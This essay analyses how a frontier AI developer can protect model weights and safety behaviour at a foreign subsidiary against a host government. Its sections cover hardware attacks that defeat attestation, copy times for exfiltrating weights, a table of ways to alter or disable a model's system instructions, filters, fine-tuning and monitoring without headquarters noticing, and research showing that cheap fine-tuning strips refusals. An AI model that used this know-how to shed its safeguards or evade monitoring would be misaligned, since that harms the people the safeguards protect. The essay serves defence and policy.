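Suppose P has given S a mirror board and the ministry's letter arrives. The directors must still consider S's interests and obey local law, but they understand P's safety policy and have no wish to please the ministry. They vote to contest the order in court and leave the filter unchanged in the meantime.

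The host may then act against the directors. A court could suspend all those who also sit on P's board, much as the Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, and their seats on that board would not protect them. Their dual role might give the judge a reason to suspend them, because directors who also run the parent are easy to accuse of putting it first. Three respected local directors, like NatWest's extra ones, would make that accusation harder to sustain, and might keep their seats if the judge suspended the others.

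On the other hand, judges often intervene because someone inside the company asks them to, as at Nexperia and Fruehauf-France. A mirror board has no local directors who might ask. The ministry might still find a manager willing to do so, or a law that lets the ministry apply to the court directly.

P's directors are safer from arrest than local ones as long as they stay in P's home country. But the whole board usually can't live there, because many countries, including India, Singapore and Australia, require at least one director to live locally. The police will go to that director first. P can give the director only one vote among many and no access to the weights, but the police could still arrest them to put pressure on P, as police in Brazil did with Facebook's executive there.

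If P's directors make all of S's decisions from home, P's tax authority may also treat S as resident there for tax purposes. Sarabia and colleagues therefore suggest that a subsidiary's directors attend most board meetings in person, in the subsidiary's country. This is sound tax advice, but if the company is in a dispute with the interior ministry, following it would put the parent's leaders in the host state on a date known in advance. Sarabia and colleagues also warn that a mirror board can make courts more willing to hold the parent liable for what the subsidiary does.

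A mirror board is more useful before a dispute reaches that stage. It keeps the group to one safety policy, because S has no separate board that might negotiate a local version. It also leaves S without local directors, such as retired politicians, whom the ministry might persuade that P is being unreasonable.

P should also hear about orders sooner, because its leaders sit on S's board. But a gag provision could limit what they learn or share. Under the British rules, S's directors could argue that they are part of S and so may know about a notice addressed to it, but they would still need permission to tell P's safety engineers. The government might also have the notice delivered to a local executive who is not on the board, then refuse permission to tell the directors.

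The board can deal with some of this in advance by resolving that P's engineers must remove the weights if a specified event occurs, much as the invasion triggered the Philips trusts. A mirror board could agree on such a resolution quickly, while local directors might reasonably ask what would happen to S's customers. The engineers would have to act before an order made removal illegal, and would need a way to do so without help from anyone on site.

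## Keeping the weights out of the host's reach

A board resolution to remove the weights from S's data centre helps only if P's engineers carry it out before the ministry acts. P can avoid this risk by never sending the weights to S. S's staff could not hand over files they do not have, even if the police arrested them, and a court-appointed manager who took over S would control a sales office but not the weights.

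### Swift moves its European messages

Swift, a Belgian cooperative, carries the messages banks send each other to move money. The messages include the names of the payer and the payee. For years Swift stored every message for 124 days at two operating centres, one in the EU and one in the United States. Each centre kept a complete backup of the other's records, so the message for a payment from Madrid to Milan was also stored in the United States.

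After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began sending subpoenas to the American centre. Swift maintained that it had "no option under US law but to comply". It had complied with 64 by late 2006, according to *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities. The subpoenas were broad enough to cover messages between European banks. Swift negotiated some limits. It copied the data into a "black box" owned by the US government, where officials then ran targeted searches.

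Newspapers revealed the arrangement in June 2006. That September, Belgium's data protection authority found a "hidden, systematic, massive and long-term violation" of European principles, but in December 2008 it concluded that Swift complied with Belgian law.

By then Swift was already rebuilding its network. Its board had approved the plan in 2007, and Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* put the one-off cost at €150 million. A new centre in Switzerland would back up the existing European one, so European messages would no longer need an American copy. After the new system started on 1 January 2010, messages between European banks stayed in Europe, but messages between Europe and America still went through the American centre.

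The United States could no longer get the record of a payment from Madrid to Milan by subpoenaing the American centre, so it had to negotiate with the EU for access. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement, and a revised one took effect on 1 August 2010. For the seven months before that, the Treasury apparently had no way to get new messages between European banks.

Under the agreement, the Treasury sends each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that it is narrow enough. If Europol approves, Swift must supply the data. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report* (2022) counted 33 requests between December 2018 and November 2021, and Europol took an average of two days to check each one. Independent overseers, one of them appointed by the Commission, reviewed all 29,807 searches that American analysts ran and blocked 114 as too broad. The agreement excludes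 ordinary euro transfers within Europe's common payments area, and the Treasury has not requested any.

American access continued, but on conditions the EU had negotiated. The agreement also lets European police ask the Treasury to run searches for them.

If P serves the host country from home, the interior ministry likewise has to ask P's home government for the weights, and that government can refuse. Swift had the added advantage that it could divide its data by region, because the United States has no part in most payments within Europe. P cannot send the host only a harmless part of a model, because any usable copy is the whole model.

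### What S could still give away

Keeping the weights at home protects less if S employs researchers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, deals with the methods and know-how behind advanced models. These are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a researcher can pass some on in a short conversation. A ministry that questioned S's researchers might learn how P trains its models, though it would still need chips, data and time to train its own.

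A government can also use a model's answers to train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report defines a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the imitation becomes noticeably better at tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic's defences rewrite some of the model's visible working as shorter paraphrases. When Anthropic tested them by training other models on real transcripts, the defences clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

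If S stores customers' conversations locally, as data-residency terms often promise, the 10,000 transcripts the ministry needs may already be on S's premises. An imitation trained on them would probably be much weaker than P's model. P can make training one harder by encrypting stored conversations with keys that only the customers hold.

### Locks for weights on site

Some customers will insist on a model that runs in their own country, and a developer that has leased a gigawatt of chips in Abu Dhabi will want to use them. P then has to send the weights and try to make them useless to anyone else.

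The basic method is encryption at rest, which scrambles the files on the disk so that someone who steals the disk can't read them without the key. The key is only a few dozen bytes long, so P can keep it at home and send it over the network when S's machines start up.

A chip can't compute with encrypted weights, so the machine has to decrypt them into its memory, and on an ordinary server the administrator can read that memory. The ministry could therefore wait until P had sent the key, then order S's administrator to copy the weights.

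Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory it uses and keeps the key inside the chip, so even an administrator with full rights sees only scrambled data. The technology first protected ordinary processors, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how Nvidia extended it to its AI chips, starting with the Hopper generation. The extension matters because an AI chip's own memory holds most of the weights while a model runs.

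P also has to know that the machine asking for the key really has this protection switched on. Remote attestation provides the evidence:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for it with a certificate.
2. When S's server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software that is loading. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint.
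3. P's key server at home sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. P's server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprint against a list of software that P has approved. If both match, it sends the key for the weights in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open.

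If the ministry orders S's engineers to install software that copies out the weights, the fingerprint changes and P's server withholds the key. If police carry off a server that is switched off, they get scrambled files. Nobody at S knows the key, so arresting them doesn't produce it. (The same check can also reveal an altered safeguard, as long as the safeguard is part of the software that the chip measures.)

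P has to trust the chipmaker for all this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis published by IBM Research, describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, complex and hard for outsiders to inspect. Even perfect protection would only keep the ministry from copying the model, and the ministry could still use it if S gave it an account.

### What physical possession adds

A host government that physically possesses the machines can open them, attach equipment and take its time. In 2025, several groups of researchers showed how much this helps an attacker.

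The most serious result, TEE.fail, came from Purdue University and Georgia Tech in October. With physical access to a server, the researchers could extract secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The stolen keys included those that sign attestations. Nvidia's protection for AI chips relies on the main processor's protected area, so the researchers could also make an unprotected machine pass Nvidia's check.

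In S's data centre, this would defeat the fourth step. P's server would receive a valid signature and an approved fingerprint, and would send the key to a machine whose memory the ministry could read.

An attack on older machines earlier that year needed only about $50 of equipment, and its discoverers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw.

The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no fix because its product was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In response to the cheaper attack, Intel had also urged customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to a feature on some of its processors that gives extra protection.

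This is a reasonable answer for most customers. A company that rents servers mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators, and it relies on the data centre's guards to keep out anyone who might physically tamper with the machines. But S's guards have to obey the police, so P can't rely on them to keep the ministry out.

A year before these attacks, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. They were studying how governments could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, where the inspected country also owns the building. They discuss a sealed enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it, and thought one version of the hardware could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. They also pointed out that anyone who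 extracts a chip's secret key can fake the chip's location. If the ministry extracted the keys, it could move the machines to a military base while they still appeared to be in S's building.

A secret operation is more dangerous to P than a raid. If armed police raid a site, someone will probably tell P, and P can stop sending keys there. If the ministry uses a gag provision and has technicians work on one server at night, P may keep sending keys for months. Cameras, seals and surprise visits by P's own staff would make this harder to hide. Machines that are already running have the key until they lose power or P finds a way to cut them off, so withholding new keys does not secure them.

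### How long a copy takes

Even someone who can read the weights still has to get them out of the building. Suppose the model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and P stores each one in a single byte. The files then take up 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). A network connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) carries 125 million bytes a second, so a copy takes

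10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (1.25 × 10<sup>8</sup>) = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

An engineer could copy the weights in a little over two hours. Many data centres have connections a hundred times as fast, which would cut the time to 80 seconds.

P can slow this down by capping how much data may leave the machines. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), the same copy takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, which gives P's security team a reasonable chance of noticing it. Limits on outgoing data are one of the ten controls on weights that Anthropic lists in its August risk report.

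The cap is practical because text is so small. A language model produces text in fragments averaging about four bytes, so 1 MB/s is enough for 250,000 fragments a second. That would serve 5,000 people at once if each received 50 fragments a second, faster than most people read. (Pictures, video and the overhead of sending data would need more.)

A cap has to grow with the number of users. A site that served 500,000 people at once would need 100 MB/s, and at that speed someone could copy out the weights in 2.8 hours, so P would have to cap each group of machines separately. Scher and Thiergart describe such a design, in which 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a narrow connection to the outside. They proposed it to prevent the chips from being used in a large training run, but it would also slow the theft of weights.

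A thief could also copy the weights at a tenth of the permitted speed, which would take 116 days but be harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic. Alternatively, the thief could compress each parameter to half a byte, which would halve the copying time but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

The network cap does not stop someone from carrying the data out by hand. A 1 TB drive fits in a pocket, and police could remove whole servers in an afternoon. The ministry could also order S's staff to replace the network equipment that enforces the cap. The cap is therefore useful against a remote hacker or a lone engineer who hopes to avoid notice, but P depends on encryption and the hardware that protects the key if the host government is willing to enter the building.

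### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive was one of its authors. It also estimated which attackers could manage each one. The five security levels (SL) describe whom a developer can keep out:

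| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

Work on the highest security level is at an early stage. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which tries to turn RAND's description into requirements for data centres, appeared only in 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cited RAND's judgement that robust protection against state-level attackers was "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies.

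The scale ranks attackers by skill and resources, so it is a poor measure of the threat from a host government, which also has legal and physical access to the site. A site could therefore be secure against foreign spies but not against the local police. Even if the interior ministry's hackers are mediocre and P's systems at home are quite safe from them, the ministry can send police and technicians into S's data centre, question the staff and keep the machines for a year.

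The help that RAND thought developers would need could also cause trouble with the host. If officials from P's own government helped to secure S's data centre, the host would have good reason to worry about what else they had installed.

### What developers promise

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. The frameworks describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and most of their commitments are voluntary. In its 2025 framework, for example, Google DeepMind recommended security levels from RAND's scale.

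Anthropic's current protections, called ASL-3, are designed to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its August risk report and adds that no leading developer can stop such attackers yet.

Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing sites run by different providers, some with weaker security. Better models also help attackers and make the weights more valuable to steal. Partners also pose a risk. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a login, which gave them access to models, including an early version of Mythos, for about two weeks. They did not reach any weights.

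Several controls that Anthropic designed to prevent theft would also help P against a compulsory order. Access to weights requires two people's approval, so an order to S's engineer isn't enough if the second person works in the home state. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, so police who seized an engineer's laptop in the host country could not use it to log in to machines in the home state. Outsiders can't judge how well these controls work in practice, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten. It has a decent reason for doing so, since the caveats would help thieves.

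Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends security at roughly SL4 and controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing the model. Such controls should also stop an engineer acting on a ministry's orders, provided the people who operate them are in another country. But Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own, reasoning that if it paused to improve security while less careful competitors continued, the world might be no safer.

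In these documents, the hostile state is a hacker or a spy. An engineer at S who copies the weights under a court order is closest to the "insider" category, but may be loyal to P and have no choice. Under an exception in Anthropic's recommendations, developers would not have to defend their weights against anyone bound by a credible safety regime that covers the whole industry. A friendly host government that joined such a regime might therefore no longer count as a threat, although its interior ministry could still demand the weights.

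P could fix this by adding orders from the host state, and employees who obey them, to the threats named in its own policy. Its security team would then have to ask what the most senior local employee at each site could hand over if ordered to.

### What each way of deploying costs

P has three realistic ways to keep its best weights away from the ministry while still selling in the country.

| Choice | What the host gets by seizing the site | Delay | Capability | Market access |
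|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve from abroad | No weights | Roughly 0.1 seconds per request over a long distance | P's best model | P loses customers who must keep their data at home |
| Send only smaller models | A permanent copy of the smaller model | None | Weaker | P loses customers who want the best model |
| Divide the key between countries | Scrambled files, if the hardware holds | Slower restarts | P's best model | Depends on whether the host accepts foreign key holders |

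Keeping the weights in a distant country adds little delay to each request. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a request to machines 12,000 kilometres away by cable needs at least 0.12 seconds to get there and back. Someone chatting with a model that takes several seconds to answer would hardly notice, but an AI agent that makes a thousand requests one after another would lose at least two minutes. P could shorten the distance by using a data centre in a friendly neighbouring country, though it would then have to trust a second host.

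The main drawback of serving from abroad is losing customers. A hospital barred from sending records across the border can't use the service. Ministries will also hesitate to depend on machines abroad after the US directive of June 2026 cut off Fable 5.

A smaller model, like an older one inside a ring-fence, has to be safe to lose. The technical locks protect it less because its files are smaller. A model with 30 billion parameters, at one byte each, could be copied out in four minutes at 1 Gbit/s, or in a little over eight hours under the 1 MB/s cap. A sensible test is whether P would be willing to publish the weights. Anthropic's policy suggests a possible limit. Its first threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. P could keep every model that reaches that threshold at home.

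That test should take account of what anyone can already download. According to the ai.rud.is summary, GLM 5.3, a freely available Chinese model, is as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. This probably overstates GLM's capability. But if a freely available model is nearly as good as the one in S's data centre, the ministry gains little by seizing P's model, so P risks little by sending it.

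Dividing the key among custodians lets P send its best model without any one of them being able to unlock it. A standard method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, treats the key as a number. Three custodians each get a different point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number. Any two can redraw the line and read off the key. One custodian alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

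Suppose P holds one point, S holds another, and a Swiss company holds the third. If the ministry seizes S's point, it still can't unlock the weights. However, S and the Swiss company could together start the model without P. The host would like this, because P's government could no longer cut the host off by giving orders to P. But the Swiss company would have to decide whether S was acting freely, and a gag provision might stop S's staff from saying that they were being coerced.

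P could instead insist that nobody can start the model without P's share of the key. That protects the safety policy but leaves the host as dependent on P as before. P and the host therefore have to agree on who may start the model when they disagree, because no division of the key can give both of them final control.

Dividing the key also protects the weights only until a machine starts, because the running machine holds the complete key in memory. Restarts become less reliable too. If a power cut stops the hospital's model overnight, two custodians in different countries have to respond before it works again. P could let the custodians' computers approve routine restarts automatically, but then a forged attestation would get both parts of the key.

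## Orders to change what the model does

Even if encryption and a divided key stop the interior ministry from copying P's model, the ministry can order S to change how the model behaves. The ministry wants to find out who wrote some anonymous posts, and the model already running in S's data centre could probably help if it stopped refusing, so the ministry may not need a copy.

### Five layers of behaviour

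Behaviour can change at five layers, and an official who can't reach one of them may be able to reach another.

The usage policy tells customers what they may do with the model, but someone has to notice a breach and act on it. When OpenAI described its agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems, it criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in such work. OpenAI was promoting its own deal, but it is right that a written ban doesn't prevent misuse by itself.

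System instructions are text that the model receives before each conversation, such as a sentence telling it not to identify private individuals. Deleting that sentence is easy, but the model may still refuse to identify them because of its training.

The filters that screen questions and answers are separate programs, often small models themselves. Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples, and it changes the weights. TikTok's American venture does something similar when it retrains ByteDance's algorithm. Monitoring doesn't affect the model's answers, but without it P can't tell which customers to ban.

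The times below are rough estimates for a competent engineer who has the access already.

| Layer | Who can change it | Time | What headquarters would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Whoever negotiates the customer's contract, or decides whether to enforce it | Months to negotiate, no time at all to ignore | The contract, but probably not a local decision to overlook a breach |
| System instructions | Anyone who can edit the application's settings | Minutes | The edit, if P keeps its own record of the settings |
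| Filters | An administrator of the software that runs the model | Minutes to switch one off, days or weeks to build a new one | Fewer blocked requests, if S reports the number honestly |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with usable weights, or with an account on a fine-tuning service | Hours to days | A changed file, unless someone trains a copy elsewhere |
| Monitoring | Whoever runs the logs | Minutes | Missing reports, or false ones |

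A narrow change is much harder to detect than a general one. If S's filter normally blocks 40 requests a day and suddenly blocks none, P will ask why, but if S exempts only the ministry's account, the count will barely change. Even if P noticed the difference, a gag provision would keep S's staff from explaining it.

### OpenAI's rules for local versions

Governments often have ordinary reasons for wanting a model to behave differently in their country. A school system wants the model to follow its own curriculum, and most countries ban some kinds of speech. Developers therefore need to decide in advance which changes they will make willingly.

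OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, is the clearest public policy of this kind. A local version may use the local language and accent, follow local law and reflect cultural norms. OpenAI was already testing a version that used the Estonian curriculum and teaching methods with students in Estonia.

Some limits apply everywhere OpenAI's models run. OpenAI promises not to let them enable mass surveillance, persecution, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, and not to let anyone use them to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life. It also promises to protect users' privacy.

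OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It also promises to identify anything added.

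The notice is a good idea because it lets users know that a government has intervened and prompts them to look elsewhere. It is easier to provide with a filter than with fine-tuning, because a filter can attach the notice automatically when it blocks an answer. A model fine-tuned to describe a subject differently has no record of what it would otherwise have written.

The policy has gaps that matter for S. The promises about facts and notices cover OpenAI's own consumer products, so a ministry's internal assistant, or an app that a local partner builds on OpenAI's models, would be subject only to the general limits. Those limits don't clearly settle the interior ministry's request. Searching everyone's posts would be mass surveillance, but identifying a few authors under a court's warrant might not be. OpenAI also doesn't explain what it would do if a government ordered it to cross one of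 those limits.

### The Emirati version of ChatGPT

On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. OpenAI officials told him it was fine-tuned for use by the Emirati government. The global version of ChatGPT would stay available in the country, and OpenAI planned to adapt it to Emirati law and tell users when a restriction applied.

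The more troubling claims come from anonymous people familiar with the project, who said the new version would accommodate the UAE's political outlook and speech restrictions as well as its language. One person who had worked on it said the UAE, as the customer, hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Albergotti wrote that the details were still unsettled and that the final version "may" restrict content.

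If the source is right, the hope conflicts with OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts, at least for a consumer product. The promise might not cover a version for civil servants, in which case OpenAI could keep it while thousands of officials used a model that favoured the government's view. They would presumably recognise that view as the government's.

OpenAI and the UAE have since grown closer. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and signed four agreements, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). One covers a project to turn regulations into a form AI can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check permit and certificate applications. A first pilot, on food imports, is already running on chips inside the UAE. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each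 assessment to the rule behind it. A senior official quoted in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) said the partnership began in early 2026.

Another agreement, for five years, lets Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. The two companies will also build products together for large organisations. These joint products may matter more than the special ChatGPT, which neither company appears to have announced is finished, because someone other than OpenAI could write the products' system instructions and deal with their users.

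Checking imports for a food agency is among the most harmless government uses of AI, but even this work gives a host government influence over the developer without ordering anything. After five years of such work, OpenAI would have a lot to lose by refusing a request from the same government.

### How Israel contracted out of the policy

A state that is a large enough customer can get the supplier to remove its usage policy before they sign a contract. Israel reportedly did this in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for cloud and AI services that it awarded to Google and Amazon in 2021.

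The terms became public in 2025 through Israeli finance ministry documents leaked to the Guardian. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes an article from +972 Magazine, describes two unusual demands. One forbids Google and Amazon to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service or they later change their policies. If they restrict it anyway, they face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. According to a ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

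The second demand arose because Israeli officials worried that a foreign court might order the companies to hand over Israel's data and forbid them to mention it. The contract reportedly requires the companies to signal any such transfer by paying Israel, within 24 hours, a sum based on the dialling code of the country concerned. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for an order from the United States (+1) and 3,900 for one from Italy (+39). If even that would reveal too much, the company pays 100,000 shekels (about $30,000). The officials acknowledged in the documents that their demands "might collide" with American law.

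In response to the report, Google said it was false to imply that the company was involved in illegal activity, and that its Nimbus terms had not changed. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. The finance ministry called the suggestion that Israel makes companies break the law "baseless", but would not discuss the terms. Neither company would say whether it had ever used the signal.

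Google had earlier described the contract differently. In 2024 its spokesperson told The Intercept that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy" (*Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*). Both accounts could be literally true if Google had agreed to a special version of those policies for Israel, as The Intercept later reported.

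Israel wanted this because its officials worried that activists might sue the companies in Europe, though they thought such lawsuits unlikely, and that employees or shareholders might press the companies to cut Israel off. A country at war doesn't want its cloud supplier to stop serving it partway through, and other host governments will draw the same conclusion.

If P signed a contract like this, the interior ministry would get much of what it wants. S would not need to disobey the central safety policy, because the policy would no longer contain the ban for this customer. P can turn down a contract, though, unlike a compulsory order. The Wire reports that Google and Amazon beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept the terms. A developer that refuses may therefore lose the work to a less careful competitor, but it keeps its own model out of the ministry's hands.

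### What Microsoft's Israeli staff told headquarters

Microsoft sold cloud and AI services to Israel's defence ministry under its ordinary terms, which ban mass surveillance of civilians. It then had trouble finding out whether the ministry was following those terms.

In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, Microsoft (2025) announced that a review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. For the review, Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. The company also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

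That August, the Guardian and two partners reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day. Davies and Abraham (2025) write in *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* that the unit had a "customised and segregated area" within Azure. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), leaked files indicated that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were stored in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, but it was unclear how much belonged to the unit.

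The May review had reportedly relied on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel. Arab News, citing the Guardian, reported that executives at headquarters had begun to doubt what those employees had told them. According to Davies and Abraham, the concern was that some staff might have concealed what they knew about Unit 8200 when the reviewers questioned them. These claims come from unnamed sources, and in its public statements Microsoft does not accuse its Israeli staff of hiding anything.

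Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal messages. They never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. He said Microsoft had therefore disabled certain services for a unit of the ministry. He also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information Microsoft could not access.

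The world's largest software company learned from a newspaper what a customer was doing in its data centres. P would be in the same position if it promised never to look at conversations and then relied on S's managers to vouch for the ministry.

The effect on Israel is disputed. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by SecurityWeek, that the move caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. But *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an op-ed from the Israel Democracy Institute, a Jerusalem think tank, argued that the cut-off had already affected signals intelligence and that the battlefield could be next. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from using its many other Azure subscriptions for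 the same purpose.

Alon Haimovich, the general manager of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that headquarters had sent investigators to Israel and questioned him over a claim that local management had not been fully transparent about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over running the Israeli business. Halverson's *Leader of Microsoft Israel to step down amid probe* reported that Microsoft gave no reason for his departure and declined to comment.

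Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published that June, confirms the earlier findings but doesn't mention the departures. In it, Microsoft promises to review national security contracts more closely, create a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously, and examine how it oversees staff with security clearances in certain foreign countries.

An employee with a security clearance usually has a legal duty to protect the host's secrets, which can include how an intelligence agency uses the product. Nobody has reported that Israel ordered Microsoft's employees to keep quiet, and because of this duty it may not have needed to. P could find that the only people at S who understand the ministry's system are forbidden to describe it. P should at least know which of its employees have accepted such duties, and should not count their answers as monitoring.

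### How easily fine-tuning removes refusals

Deleting instructions and switching off filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Unfortunately, further training removes these quite cheaply.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured how often models give harmful answers after fine-tuning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 330 harmful requests in eleven categories and had another model grade the answers. At first, 1.8% of the answers were fully harmful. The researchers then used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune the model on ten examples of harmful requests and obedient answers, which cost less than 20 cents, and the share rose to 88.8%. For Meta's small Llama 2 model, whose weights are public, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% after ten examples and to 80% after a hundred.

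The same researchers found that harmless training can also weaken refusals. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a common set of ordinary instructions raised its rate of harmful answers from about 6% to about 32%. A developer that adapts a model to a country's dialect and school curriculum could therefore accidentally weaken the model's safeguards. P should repeat its safety tests after every local adaptation.

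Those models are old, and providers now screen the examples that customers submit. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025) reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could still be fine-tuned to comply fully with requests for help with serious crimes. S's engineers may therefore need only an account that lets them fine-tune the model, not access to its weights, which is a good reason for P to do all fine-tuning in its home country.

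Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data has given a more hopeful result. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models stayed poor at the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about it. Earlier defences, added after the main training, had failed more than ten times sooner. The models could still use dangerous information that someone pasted into the conversation.

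This would help P most with the version it sends abroad, but only for narrow subjects. The interior ministry wants the model to compare writing styles and notice personal details. Any model that reads well can do this to some extent, and P can't filter that ability out without ruining the product.

### Releases that only P can sign

P can make S's machines reject any version of the model P has not approved. P puts the weights, filters and system instructions into one package, computes the package's fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key it keeps at home. Before loading a package, the machine recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If S's engineers fine-tune the weights or delete one line of the instructions, the check fails.

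An administrator who controls the machine could install software that skips the check. The signature therefore has to be combined with attestation, and it has the same weakness as attestation against someone with physical access.

The ministry can also order S to reinstall an old release. Suppose P finds that its spring version helps people unmask anonymous authors and fixes this in the summer. The spring version still has a valid signature, so the machine would accept it. P can prevent this by numbering its releases and having the machine reject any release with a lower number than the last one installed, or by letting signatures expire.

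The package also can't contain everything. Customers need to write some of their own instructions for the product to be useful to them. The signature also doesn't cover contracts or a decision to ignore the logs.

The host may object that P could sign a harmful update, perhaps because P's own government ordered one. The machine could require two signatures, one from P and one from the host's safety agency, so that neither could change the model alone. This arrangement would have blocked an order to loosen the filter, and would also block a secret American order to make the model spy on its users. If the two sides disagreed, the current version would keep running, so P would still need a separate way to stop a model that turned out to be dangerous.

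### Testing the model from abroad

P can also open ordinary customer accounts, send test questions to the model in S's data centre and compare its answers with those of a reference copy at home. If the software reports the probability the model assigned to each word, P can compare these probabilities too. Fine-tuning would normally shift them even where the answer stayed the same.

The number of tests P needs depends on how widely the behaviour has changed. If a change affects 1% of P's test questions, 300 random tests have a

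1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95,

or 95%, chance of hitting at least one. If it affects one question in 10,000, P needs about 30,000 tests for the same chance. A computer can send that many in a day, so volume isn't the main difficulty.

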